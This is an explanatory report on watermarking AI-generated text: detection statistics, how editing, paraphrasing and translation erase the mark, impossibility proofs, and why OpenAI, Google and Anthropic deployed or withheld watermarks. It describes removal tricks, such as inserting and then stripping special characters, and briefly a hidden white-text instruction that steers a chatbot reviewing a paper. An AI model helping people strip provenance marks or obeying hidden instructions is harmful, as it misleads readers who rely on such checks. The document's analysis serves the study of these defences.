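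The detector then needs a language model as well as the key, but even the small model recovers much of the lost signal, and it needs only 1.4 gigabytes of graphics memory. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, also weights tokens, after grouping them by probability. Mistral reports that it finds more of TextSeal's watermarked texts than Meta's own entropy-weighted detector does, so the detection rate depends on the detector as well as the watermark.

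### Detection rates on unedited text

OpenAI tested textGrain on passages about different subjects. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI called the rates for mathematics "substantially lower". These figures are for unedited text and, as Rijo's title indicates, fall quickly once someone changes the words.

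Mistral reports that Keyrings detects 91–95% of watermarked 256-token outputs from a model it calls ML4, at a stricter false-alarm target of 0.1%. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested several watermarks at that target on 200-token answers to general questions, using settings that reduced the variety of the text by the same amount for each method. All the answers came from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

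| Company that ran the test | Watermark | Text | Target false positive rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Psychology, 200 tokens | 1% | about 80% |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Psychology, 400 tokens | 1% | about 95% |
| Mistral | Keyrings | ML4 outputs, 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% |
| Meta | TextSeal2 | General answers, 200 tokens | 0.1% | 91% |
| Meta | textGrain, rebuilt | General answers, 200 tokens | 0.1% | 89% |
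| Meta | SynthID-Text | General answers, 200 tokens | 0.1% | 89% |
| Meta | TextSeal | General answers, 200 tokens | 0.1% | 81% |

This table shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the test conditions differed. textGrain is listed at about 80% in OpenAI's test and 89% in Meta's, even though the passages were equally long and Meta's threshold was ten times stricter. Meta used a different model, different questions, its own reconstruction of the code and its own setting for the watermark's strength, and any of these could account for the difference. Comparing OpenAI's 80% with Mistral's 91–95% raises the same problems, and those passages also differed in length.

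TextSeal's results vary just as much. It detected 81% of the answers in the table, but only 63% at the same target in an earlier test by Sander, Chang and colleagues. That test used another model, a lower temperature and questions in five languages, and the answers averaged just 150 tokens.

Rows from the same test are easier to compare, but even there the gap between 89% and 91% is within the margin of error.

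How a company runs its model can matter more than which watermark it uses. When Sander, Fernandez and colleagues switched on speculative decoding, detection fell from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text, from 89% to 67% for textGrain and from 81% to 71% for TextSeal. It fell only from 91% to 89% for TextSeal2, which Meta designed for use with speculative decoding.

These losses partly reflect how Meta set up the competing methods, each of which used a separate key for the last token of every drafting round. With OpenAI's own procedure, textGrain kept 84%, but generation was slightly slower. A rate measured without speculative decoding may still be too optimistic for a service that uses it.

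### When a 1% false positive rate is not 1%

All these thresholds are valid only if the keyed numbers in unwatermarked text are random and independent of one another, which they aren't when phrases repeat. Suppose a 200-token text by a human author contains the same sequence of four tokens 20 times. If the detector uses three tokens of context, it assigns the same *R* to the fourth token every time. If that number is 0.99, the repetitions add 92 to the score, while 20 unrelated tokens would add 20 on average. The other 180 tokens add about 180, which brings the total to about 272, well above the threshold of 234, so the detector wrongly flags the text as watermarked.

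The usual correction, which Sander, Chang and colleagues use in all their tests, is to count each combination of context and token only once. In this example the detector would score 181 tokens instead of 200 and use the threshold for 181. A chorus or a repeated disclaimer then adds no evidence after its first appearance.

The correction works within one text but not across texts. A provider that uses one key for months gives a stock phrase the same score in every document that contains it. These effects should average out across varied articles, but they might not across nearly identical form letters, because the detector could flag almost all of them with one key and almost none with another. The mathematical guarantee holds on average over possible keys, so a provider also has to test the particular key it uses, ideally on the kinds of text that people will submit.

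To check their calculations on real text, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta ran their detectors on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each and compared the false positive rate with the target. With the plain score, the two agreed closely down to a target of about 0.01%, or 100 expected false positives in a million. With entropy weighting, TextSeal's false positive rate also stayed within the target. This is good evidence that the calculations hold for ordinary English prose of that length. Poems, contracts and computer code repeat themselves in other ways and would need separate tests.

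False positives also become more likely when a detector makes several attempts. Meta's detector can search inside a document for a watermarked passage, using overlapping windows of different lengths. It would search about 32 windows in a 400-token article if each window had at least 50 tokens. If each window had a 1% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 27%. Overlapping windows share tokens, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 1%. The detector therefore requires stronger evidence from each window when it has searched more of them. An editor who tries several providers' detectors needs to make a similar correction.

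The search can be worthwhile despite this drawback. Sander, Chang and colleagues placed a 400-token watermarked block in unwatermarked Wikipedia text. A single test of the whole document no longer detected the watermark at the 1% level once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens, but the search found the block in a 12,000-token document with a p-value below 1 in 10,000.

SynthID-Text comes with a choice of tests. One compares the average of the tournament scores with what chance would produce, much like the tests above. The other, a Bayesian detector, learns from sample texts to estimate the probability that a text carries the watermark. Sander, Chang and colleagues left the Bayesian detector out of their comparison because it has no controlled false positive rate and its estimates depend on its training texts. A provider can still set a threshold by running such a detector on many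 unwatermarked texts and counting how many it flags, but the resulting false positive rate holds only for similar texts. By contrast, Mistral says that TextOrca's p-values need no calibration and are conservative, meaning that they err on the side of missing a watermark.

### Published error rates for deployed systems

Someone who gets a result from a company's detector needs to know that detector's error rate with the company's actual key, models and settings.

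OpenAI has published the most information of this kind for a watermark it uses in its products. Its detection rates apply only under certain conditions, and it warns in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that text watermarking and detection "remain early technologies with significant limitations". The 1% false positive rate is a target, and neither Rijo nor 樊 reports a measured rate. OpenAI did not open the detector to the public at launch, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

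According to The Next Web, by mid-August 2026 Anthropic had begun marking Claude's text but had not released a detector or published false positive or false negative rates. Meta measured a false positive rate on Wikipedia, but for a research setup. Mistral's 91–95% figure also comes from its own experiments with a target rate.

Gemini uses SynthID-Text, and Claude's watermark builds on it. But Meta's 89% and 50% figures for SynthID-Text come from an open-weight model with Meta's settings, so neither can be taken as the detection rate for text from Gemini or Claude.

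## Testing whether the mark survives editing, rewriting and translation

The detection rates given so far apply to text exactly as the model wrote it. Before an article appears on a website, someone may correct it, shorten it, combine it with other copy or translate it. In a study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) lists robustness among the AI Act's requirements and defines it partly as "resilience to editing". Changing words weakens the evidence for every watermark described so far, by an amount that depends on how many changes there are and where they fall.

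### Why one changed word spoils several scores

A token's score also depends on the few tokens before it, so changing one token affects several scores. TextSeal uses the three preceding tokens, so if someone replaces "overcast", the detector gets unrelated numbers for the new word and the three unchanged tokens after it. The scores of these four tokens then average 1, as they would in text without the watermark.

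Suppose someone replaces a share *e* of the tokens at random. A score survives only if its own token and the *k* tokens before it are all unchanged. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues put the probability of this at about (1 − *e*)^(*k*+1). When *k* is 3, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 66% of the scores intact, and replacing 25% leaves 32%.

For the editor's 400-token article, with Gumbel-max sampling and 0.5 nats of entropy per token, the watermark raises the average score to about 129 above the average for unwatermarked text. This margin falls to about 85 after 10% of the tokens change, and to about 41 after 25% change. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 48 above the unwatermarked average, so the detector would miss the typical article after 25% of its tokens change, even though three quarters of the text is still the model's.

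Changes do much less damage when they are all in one place than when the same number are scattered through the text. If someone rewrites 100 consecutive tokens of the article, only those tokens and the next three lose their scores, and the rise is still about 96. Moving a paragraph removes a few scores at each join. A completely new introduction can therefore weaken detection less than small corrections throughout the text.

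A shorter context makes a watermark more robust. The green-list method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses one preceding token, so 200 changes in a 1,000-token text can turn at most 400 positions red. If every token was green at first, at least 600 would stay green, which is 6.3 standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. A real text would not start out entirely green, but nobody without the key could choose the most damaging changes. In the earlier example with 80/20 choices, about 655 of 1,000 tokens would be green at first and about 599 after 200 random replacements.

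*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* divides the vocabulary only once and uses the same groups at every position, so changing a word affects only that word's score. But because the watermark always favors the same words, outsiders can more easily learn the pattern and forge it.

Longer contexts can also help estimate how much of a text has changed, even without the original. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues merged six keys, each with a different context length between 2 and 10 tokens. Edits destroy the evidence from the longest contexts first, so the differences between the keys indicate the amount of editing. When the team replaced 5% or 12% of the tokens across 1,000 answers, the estimates were 4.5% and 11.7%. For single 200-token answers with 12% replaced, however, the median estimate was only 5.9%. The long contexts also made the watermark more fragile. With 12% of tokens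 replaced, the detector found it in 33% of answers, compared with 58% for a two-key version with three-token contexts. A provider could use this method to study how people edit its output in general, but not to judge one short article.

### Measured losses

OpenAI tested its textGrain watermark on 400-token texts after replacing some of the words with synonyms. According to 樊, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced and to 17% when 25% were replaced, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The 92% rate for unedited text is slightly below the 95% that OpenAI reported for psychology passages of this length, so the editing test probably used other material.

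Meta's test used 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each and a stricter target of 0.1%. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues replaced words at random and, in a separate trial, had a small language model paraphrase each answer.

| Company that ran the test | Watermark | Tokens | Unedited | 10% replaced | 20% replaced | 25% replaced | Paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | textGrain | 400 | 92% | 66% | – | 17% | – |
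| Meta | textGrain, rebuilt | 200 | 91% | 63% | 24% | – | 5% |
| Meta | TextSeal | 200 | 82% | 46% | 16% | – | 3% |
| Meta | TextSeal2 | 200 | 92% | 64% | 27% | – | 6% |

Meta's test replaces words with random ones, which would turn most articles into nonsense, so it is not a realistic model of editing. This makes little difference to the detector, because the keyed number for a synonym is as unrelated to the original word's number as the number for any other word. The two tests agree that a watermark that survives in roughly two thirds of texts at 10% replacement is mostly gone at 20% or 25%.

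After paraphrasing, the detectors still flagged 3–6% of the answers, far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Some paraphrases evidently kept enough of the original wording to be detected, but a rate this low is of little practical use for checking a single short article.

Meta didn't test SynthID-Text here, so the results don't cover the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude. If those products use four preceding tokens, as Dathathri and colleagues did in their experiments, the formula predicts that about 59% of scores survive when 10% of tokens change and 24% survive when 25% change, somewhat fewer than with three tokens. Detection rates would also depend on how strong the watermark was before the changes.

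The companies have warned about rewriting and translation but have not given detection rates for them. 樊 lists rewriting, translation and cutting a text short as possible causes of a missed textGrain watermark, and Rijo writes that the pattern "mostly disappears" when someone rewords or translates the text. Axios reports a similar warning from Anthropic that the mark may be undetectable in text that is heavily rewritten, mixed with other copy or too short.

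OpenAI described the same weakness in 2024. The Decoder (2024) reported that the company's earlier, unreleased detector worked well on paraphrased text but poorly on text that had been translated or rewritten by another model. OpenAI called the detector "trivial" to get around. It gave no figures for paraphrasing, so its claim of good performance there is hard to compare with the 2026 results.

Translation is the clearest example of how a watermark can be lost, because hardly any of the original tokens remain. If a second watermarked model translates or rewrites the text, the editor would need the detector from that model's provider to find a mark.

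### Marked passages in longer texts

Surrounding text can hide the watermark even if nobody edits the AI's words. The score rises by about 129 if all 400 tokens of the editor's article carry the mark, but by only about 13 if 40 of them do. The standard deviation is 20, so a rise of 13 is well within ordinary variation. About 150 tokens must be marked for the average score to reach the 1% threshold. A test of the whole article would therefore usually miss a single AI-written paragraph among human-written ones.

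A marked block raises the score by the same amount in a longer document, but the noise grows. A block of 400 tokens adds 129 to the score of a 4,000-token document, where the standard deviation is 63. That is a rise of about 2 standard deviations, compared with 6.5 when the block is tested alone, and is too little to reach the 1% threshold. In an experiment with Wikipedia text, Sander, Chang and colleagues found that the test of the whole document failed at about this length.

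TextSeal's search for marked passages, which succeeded there, has three steps:

1. It scores overlapping windows of 50 tokens, 100 tokens, 200 tokens and so on, each starting halfway through the previous one.
2. It picks out the window whose score is hardest to explain by chance, sets those tokens aside and repeats the search on the rest, up to five times.
3. It compares the result for the whole document with those for the best window and for several windows together, after correcting each for the number of possibilities it tried.

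At tenfold dilution, this search still detects the watermark confidently, because the correction for searching is small compared with the strength of the evidence. A 4,000-token document has about 320 windows, and choosing among three strategies triples the correction, so the evidence has to be about a thousand times stronger. At 0.5 nats per token, only about one unmarked window in 500 million would score as high as a window that exactly covers the marked block.

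The search works less well when the marked text is in small pieces. Sander, Chang and colleagues also split the 400 tokens into equal fragments and spread them through an 8,000-token document. The search found the watermark with up to three fragments but weakened at five, when each was about 80 tokens long.

They also suggest that 800 marked tokens in five pieces would be easy to find in a 100,000-token document if the marked tokens scored 1.2 on average. Their own correction makes this doubtful. About one unmarked text in 20 million would score as high as those 800 tokens, but there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to choose five windows from the 8,000 in such a document. The formula behind the suggestion leaves out constant factors, which matter here.

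Once TextSeal has established that a document contains a watermark, it can highlight the passages with high scores without repeating the strict corrections. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) studies the finer problem of identifying which individual tokens still carry evidence of the watermark. These tokens may be few, scattered and of unequal strength. Highlighting could help the editor distinguish an article with one AI-written paragraph from one written entirely by AI. It would not show that a person wrote the remaining passages, because editing could have removed the watermark there.

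### Why long texts can survive a paraphrase

"On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models", published later in 2023 by the team that developed the green-list watermark, reported more encouraging results. The watermark remained detectable after people or machines paraphrased the text, because paraphrases tend to keep short sequences of the original words and sometimes longer fragments. After strong paraphrasing by people, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, with the false positive rate set at 1 in 100,000.

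This is compatible with Meta's much lower rates, which come from 200-token answers and a different kind of watermark. If a paraphrase preserves a fifth of the scores, the signal per token also falls to a fifth, as in the earlier comparison of 0.5 and 0.1 nats per token. The average score would then need about 1,350 tokens instead of 60 to reach the 1% threshold. A long report could contain enough surviving fragments, but the editor's 300-word article probably could not.

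A better test could recover some of the remaining evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee treat an edited text as a mixture in which a share *ε* of the scores still depends on the key. In a long text of *n* tokens, textGrain with a fixed number of columns remains detectable if *ε*Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*, where Δ is the probability that the next token is not the model's top choice. The same condition applies to Gumbel-max sampling, with *ε*√Δ in place of *ε*Δ. When Δ is 4%, *ε* is multiplied by 0.04 for textGrain and by 0.2 for Gumbel-max, so editing and predictable wording together weaken detection of textGrain more.

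Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that when a fixed share of the text remains marked, OpenAI's test, which simply adds up the token scores, uses the evidence less efficiently than the best possible test. They propose another test, based on the same scores, that reaches the theoretical limit without knowing how much of the text has been edited. The optimality results concern very long texts, so it is still unknown how much the new test would improve the 17% rate for OpenAI's 400-token texts.

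### The argument that no watermark can resist every attack

Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, ask whether a cleverer design could solve the problem completely. They call a watermark "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the prompt.
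- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of them can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

In the proof, the attacker needs neither the key nor knowledge of how the watermark works. The attacker can also use tools weaker than the model that wrote the text, since recognizing an acceptable sentence is easier than writing an excellent article.

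A prompt such as "review this kettle" has a huge number of good answers. After enough changes that preserve quality, the review is effectively a random draw from all of them and no longer depends on the one the model wrote. The detector cannot flag most good reviews, because it would then also flag reviews by people. It therefore flags the changed review at about its false positive rate, the rate at which it flags unwatermarked reviews.

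Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three published text watermarks, including the green list, and removed all three with only a minor loss of quality. The proof applies to any watermark that meets the assumptions, including designs not yet invented.

#### Watermarks based on meaning

Semantic watermarks base the pattern on a passage's meaning, instead of the exact preceding tokens, to help it survive paraphrasing. *PostMark* (2024) adds this kind of watermark after a model has finished writing. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, is used to choose a set of words that suit the passage. A separate language model then works those words into the text. Since a paraphrase has nearly the same meaning, the detector can derive nearly the same set from it and check how many of the words are present.

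*PostMark* reports relatively high detection rates even after paraphrasing. Its method doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so a company could add the watermark to text from another company's model. But the method changes finished writing to insert chosen words, so Gruber's complaint about adulterated prose applies fully here, though it is weak against distortion-free sampling.

Sander, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that semantic watermarks are more robust, but left them out of their tests because they need an extra model, which makes them harder to deploy. The watermarks that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have described all depend on exact tokens.

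The impossibility proof also applies to semantic watermarks, since a long enough series of changes can alter the meaning as well. But someone spreading a particular message needs to keep that message and cannot accept just any good answer to the prompt, so the second assumption is less realistic here than for a watermark in the wording alone.

#### Proofs that removal must cost quality

Cryptographers have also proved a seemingly opposite result, that for one kind of watermark an attacker cannot remove the mark without making the text worse. In tests on two small open-weight models, the strongest attack they tried reduced the detection rate to 50% only after the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

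The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the attacker. The second proof assumes that the attacker cannot produce good text without the watermarked model. Otherwise the attacker could write something from scratch, which no watermark can prevent. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can recognize good text and keep changing it without spoiling it.

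For ordinary web text, Zhang and colleagues' assumptions are more realistic than the cryptographers' assumption. Most readers can tell whether an edited product review or travel article still makes sense, and such texts allow many equally good wordings. Anyone can download a capable model, such as the Qwen models that Meta used in its tests, or write the text without AI. The cryptographers' assumption is more plausible for work that only the best models can do, such as a difficult mathematical proof. But a proof leaves little choice of wording, so a watermark based on exact tokens would be weak even before any editing.

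Zhang and colleagues assume that changes can turn one answer into practically any other good answer, which is harder to confirm for a long article with a fixed set of facts. This hardly matters for watermarks based on exact tokens, because the evidence disappears once enough of the wording has changed, long before the article has become a random draw from all good articles on its subject.

### Copying, editing and deliberate removal

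The impossibility proof assumes that someone is trying to remove the watermark, so it is little help in estimating how often a detector would find marks on the web, where many people publish AI text without thinking about watermarks.

Someone who copies an answer straight into a website leaves the wording intact, so detection rates should be close to those for unedited text of the same length. Detection gets worse mainly when the person copies only part of the answer or places it among other text. A copied paragraph of 50 tokens would often be too short to test.

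The effect of normal editing depends on how much of the text changes. When Sander, Fernandez and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in 200-token answers, TextSeal2's detection rate fell from 92% to 83%, so a light copy-edit often leaves enough evidence. A careful editor who rewords every sentence could easily change a quarter of the words and unintentionally remove most of the signal. A missing watermark is therefore no sign that someone tried to hide the use of AI. Detectors are also more likely to catch carelessly published AI text than AI text that a person has thoroughly revised.

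Current watermarks offer little protection against deliberate removal. In Meta's test, a single paraphrase by a small model cut detection to 3–6%, and a determined person could keep paraphrasing until the text read well and the original wording was gone. Semantic watermarks could make removal more work, but only if providers accepted the extra cost and the changes to the finished prose. Even then, a person who wanted unmarked text could use a model that doesn't add a watermark.

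## Deciding whether to deploy: why companies marked images before text

An editor can find a watermark only if the company behind the model chose to add one. OpenAI had a prototype text watermark from 2022 but did not release it. It began attaching records of origin to its images in 2024, but did not start marking text until October 2026, when it did so in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

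In a case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, OpenAI (2024) says it hired a researcher in 2022 to work on text watermarking. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, attributes OpenAI's watermarking tool to Scott Aaronson. Aaronson, who invented Gumbel-max sampling, spent two years on a safety project at the company. In late 2022 he said the company would publish more about the tool within months, but it had not done so by August 2024.

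By then OpenAI's staff had debated the tool for about two years, and it had been ready for about a year. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*, internal documents put the tool's effectiveness at 99.9% when ChatGPT had written enough new text. This figure is hard to compare with the rates OpenAI published for textGrain in 2026 because it comes without a text length or a false positive rate.

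After the newspaper's report, OpenAI gave its reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). One was that people could easily get around the watermark. They could translate or reword the text, or ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then remove those characters from its output. Removing them almost completely defeats a watermark that computes its numbers from the preceding tokens, as Aaronson's scheme does. The preceding tokens are no longer the ones the model used, so the detector computes unrelated numbers for nearly every word.

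OpenAI also worried that a detector could stigmatize the use of AI as a writing aid for people who write in a second language. This could happen even if the detector never made a mistake. A researcher who drafts a paper in awkward English and has ChatGPT rewrite it would end up with marked text, while a fluent colleague with equally original ideas may not need the help.

In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text, partly because teachers had asked for one. It withdrew the tool in July because accuracy was low and people might rely on it for serious decisions despite the stated limitations. A watermark detector would probably have been much more accurate, but a school could still have taken evidence that ChatGPT had processed a text as proof that the student had cheated.

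The Decoder reports that OpenAI decided in June 2024 to look at less controversial alternatives. Staff had also discussed offering the detector to educators, or to companies that help schools find plagiarism. OpenAI wanted a plan by the fall for influencing public opinion and legislation, and feared that without one it would risk its "credibility as responsible actors."

### Two surveys with different questions

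Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of two surveys from April 2023. In one, which OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

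The worldwide survey is probably the one in OpenAI's case study, which had 18,000 respondents in nine countries.

The results are compatible, because someone can want a tool for checking other people's writing and still prefer that nobody check their own. In a newer poll, reported in JUST Capital's *Why 93% of Investors Support AI Watermarking*, 81% of the American public said in spring 2026 that companies should use a watermark to indicate AI-generated content. This poll also covered only the general principle, so it gives little indication of how many of them would accept a watermark in their own cover letters.

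The 30% figure mattered more for OpenAI's revenue, but it is easy to overinterpret. "Use less" could mean anything from moving one task elsewhere to leaving altogether, and people often don't do what they say they will in surveys. Respondents were also answering about a case where a rival didn't watermark its text, so the figure doesn't show how many would cut back if every major company did.

Because of that condition, Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) asked whether this was an especially intractable collective action problem. All the companies could be better off if they all marked text, but each has a reason not to go first. Willison added that going first would achieve little, because determined cheats could switch to a model without a watermark.

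### What OpenAI added to images in 2024

In February 2024 OpenAI announced that images from DALL·E 3, its image model at the time, would carry C2PA metadata, the signed record of origin described earlier. Some of the press called this a watermark, and IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Announces Watermark For Authenticating DALL-E 3 Images* that OpenAI would embed watermarks "directly into images". OpenAI's pages describe metadata, which is stored in the image file without changing the pixels.

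The record could also track edits made with OpenAI's own tools. In OpenAI's example, a user generates an image of a caterpillar and then has ChatGPT add a Santa hat, and the updated record lists both the original and the edit. A cryptographic signature makes the record hard to fake or alter.

The metadata record was much easier to lose. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes OpenAI's warning that most social media platforms remove metadata from uploaded images and that a screenshot can remove it too. An image without the record therefore "may or may not have been generated with ChatGPT". The record was most useful to someone who had received the original file.

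OpenAI's case study compares metadata, hidden watermarks and a classifier trained to recognize DALL·E 3 images, and explains why the company initially favored the classifier. In early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression. In May 2024, when OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply for access, it reported that the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. The classifier was less reliable at distinguishing DALL·E 3 images from those made by other companies' models, flagging 5–10% of the latter.

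The case study also says that even unsophisticated users could easily get around metadata. OpenAI used metadata for images anyway, so it cannot have held back the text watermark only because it was easy to get around.

Several other differences probably mattered. At the time, OpenAI considered fake images and audio a greater risk than AI-written text. The voluntary commitments it and other companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered only audio and visual content. Signed metadata also avoids the statistical false alarms that a watermark detector produces. Users who disliked the metadata could remove it by taking a screenshot, so few had a reason to switch to a competitor.

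### Pixel watermarks and a public checking tool

OpenAI used other marks for some products, including a visible watermark on videos from its Sora model and an inaudible one in speech from Voice Engine. In May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark to the pixels of images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface, while keeping the metadata. OpenAI notes that the watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata.

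The watermark has limits too. OpenAI's help page warns that compression, cropping, noise and other edits can degrade it.

Along with the pixel watermark, OpenAI introduced a public tool that checks uploaded images for both signals. But in 2024 it had thought it wiser to restrict access to its image classifier. In July 2026 OpenAI extended SynthID and the checking tool to audio and let developers run checks from their own software. The tool also accepts PDFs. If it finds no signal, the result is inconclusive, because the signals may have been lost or the file may predate them.

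OpenAI had not yet extended marking to text. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published the same day as the audio update, it promised to do so "as standards and tooling continue to mature".

### Why images are easier to mark

An image offers far more places to hide a pattern than text does. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million color values, each a number from 0 to 255. In a simple watermark, a key determines whether the program raises or lowers each value by 1, so 120 becomes 121 or 119, a change nobody would see.

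To test the picture, a detector subtracts the average color value from each value, multiplies each difference by the key's +1 or −1 for that value, and adds up the results. The total averages about 3.1 million for a marked picture, while the positive and negative terms mostly cancel for an unmarked one. If color values typically differ from the average by 50, the total has a standard deviation of about 50 × √3,100,000, or 88,000, so the watermark raises the total by about 35 standard deviations.

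The editor's 400-token article, with 0.5 nats of entropy per token, reached only 6.5 standard deviations. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area would still leave about 18, if the detector could locate the crop in the original image. A quarter of the article would leave about 3.2, not far above the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

Practical image watermarks need more elaborate patterns, because resizing moves the pixels and compression changes their values. But they start with far more evidence than a detector needs. Text has no such surplus, because a word can't be changed imperceptibly, as a pixel can, and at many positions only one word fits.

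People also often repost pictures unchanged, or as screenshots that look almost identical, but they routinely shorten, correct and reword text.

A positive result is often easier to interpret for an image as well. When someone types a prompt and gets a picture, the model has drawn all of it. A marked press release may be a person's draft that a model polished. (AI-edited photographs raise the same difficulty, but polishing a person's work is an especially common use of language models.)

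Image providers could start by attaching metadata, which is easier than watermarking. InfoQ (2026) reports that the industry converged on C2PA's metadata standard for images, audio and video. Plain text has no place for metadata, so a company that wanted to mark text that people copy and paste had to start with watermarking.

### Who benefits from a text watermark, and who pays

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that text watermarks had seen little use mainly because the companies that would have to add them gain little from doing so. They identify these obstacles:

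- **Competitive risk.** Users who fear that others will label their work as AI-generated can move to a company that doesn't mark text, or run an open-weight model themselves.
- **Control of the detector.** If anyone can use it, attackers can probe it and learn to forge the mark. If only selected groups can, the provider needs costly infrastructure and faces questions about fairness and competition law.
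- **Attribution.** A yes-or-no result ignores the work a person put into prompts and revisions, and it can unfairly penalize people who use AI for help with a foreign language.

The 2025 version also lists weak robustness as a barrier, but the abstract of the conference version (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) no longer does. OpenAI's image metadata supports that change, since a company may well deploy a fragile mark if it costs little and upsets few users.

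*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) also points out that the company that adds the watermark bears the downsides, while the benefit may go to someone else. If Claude's watermark helps the editor reject an article, the editor benefits, but Anthropic may have annoyed a customer.

Liu and colleagues therefore look for uses that also benefit whoever adds the mark. A company could use its watermark to remove its own models' output from future training data, since training on too much of it can make models worse. The company could keep the detector to itself, and users would have little to fear.

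Researchers have also proposed marks that don't depend on the provider choosing to deploy them. The organizers of a scientific conference could hide an instruction in a submitted paper, in white text on a white background, to favor words that begin with certain letters. If a reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot, the review will contain unusually many of those words. This works only when the person checking controls what the model reads, so it would not help with an article from an unknown website. Attackers also hide instructions in documents, so AI companies train models to ignore them, which may make this method less effective.

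Others want the law to require watermarks, as it requires seat belts. The harm from misused AI text is spread across many people, so no single company has a strong financial reason to prevent it. Liu and colleagues reply that regulation is slow, varies between countries and cannot achieve wide adoption by itself.

OpenAI's history supports the case for a legal duty. The company had a text watermark ready by about 2023 but did not release it for years, then introduced text marking when EU law required it. A duty on all major providers also reduces the fear of losing users behind the 30% figure, because users in the EU have fewer unmarked rivals to switch to. Some of that fear will remain as long as people can run unmarked models on their own computers.

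### Why Google could go first

Google is a counterexample to the competitive-risk argument. It has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, before the EU duty applied, even though its main competitors did not. Liu and colleagues say this is the only deployment they know of, but do not explain why Google accepted a risk that OpenAI avoided.

Google may have been willing to watermark Gemini's text partly because users had little reason to object. In August 2024, Daily Nous noted that Google's detection technology was in beta testing and not widely available. A student whose teacher cannot run the detector loses nothing by using a watermarked model. Google may also have wanted to recognize its own text on the web. Liu and colleagues recommend this, but they do not report that Google does it.

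Google's experience shows that a company can watermark text voluntarily, but it is weak evidence about whether users would leave over a watermark. The ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses don't settle the question either, because they measured whether people liked the answers, and raters usually don't know whether a response carries a watermark.

If this explanation is right, the risk of losing users to competitors depends heavily on who can use the detector. Restricting access drives away few users, but it also means the detector helps few editors. Wider access makes the watermark more useful but gives people who hide their use of AI a reason to switch.

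### Did Claude's users leave?

The announcement of Claude's watermark in August 2026 was a better test, because Anthropic also promised a detector. Within days, many people posted on X that they had canceled their subscriptions. John Ennis, who writes about mathematics and AI, posted a screenshot of a cancellation that gave the "ridiculous watermark idea" as the reason, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*. Another user asked why someone outside the EU should have to watermark work done with a paid subscription.

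Some users openly said that they did not want clients or teachers to find out they used AI. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick has no sympathy for people who want to cheat, but worries about those who use AI responsibly. A person who has a model review a draft could face the same accusation as one who has it write everything, because the watermark shows only whether AI was used at all. Liu and colleagues describe this as the attribution problem. Masnick also points out that the anger came even though Google had apparently been doing something similar.

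No published figures show that users left because of the watermark. Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased since the announcement, and Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence of a material loss of customers. Gizmodo reported that people regularly announce on X that they are canceling AI subscriptions, and that some who left Claude that week also cited an unrelated news story.

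The evidence is weak on both sides. Posts on X overrepresent angry customers. Anthropic has an interest in playing down losses, and its statement gave no numbers and covered only the first days. Someone who keeps a subscription but writes cover letters with another model would count toward the 30% in OpenAI's survey but not toward Anthropic's cancellations.

Anthropic has since nearly created the situation the survey described. It marks text worldwide, while OpenAI marks ChatGPT text only in the EU, so a Claude user in New York can easily switch to a rival whose text is unmarked. Figures on how much people outside the EU use each model for writing would be a much better test than cancellations in one week of August.

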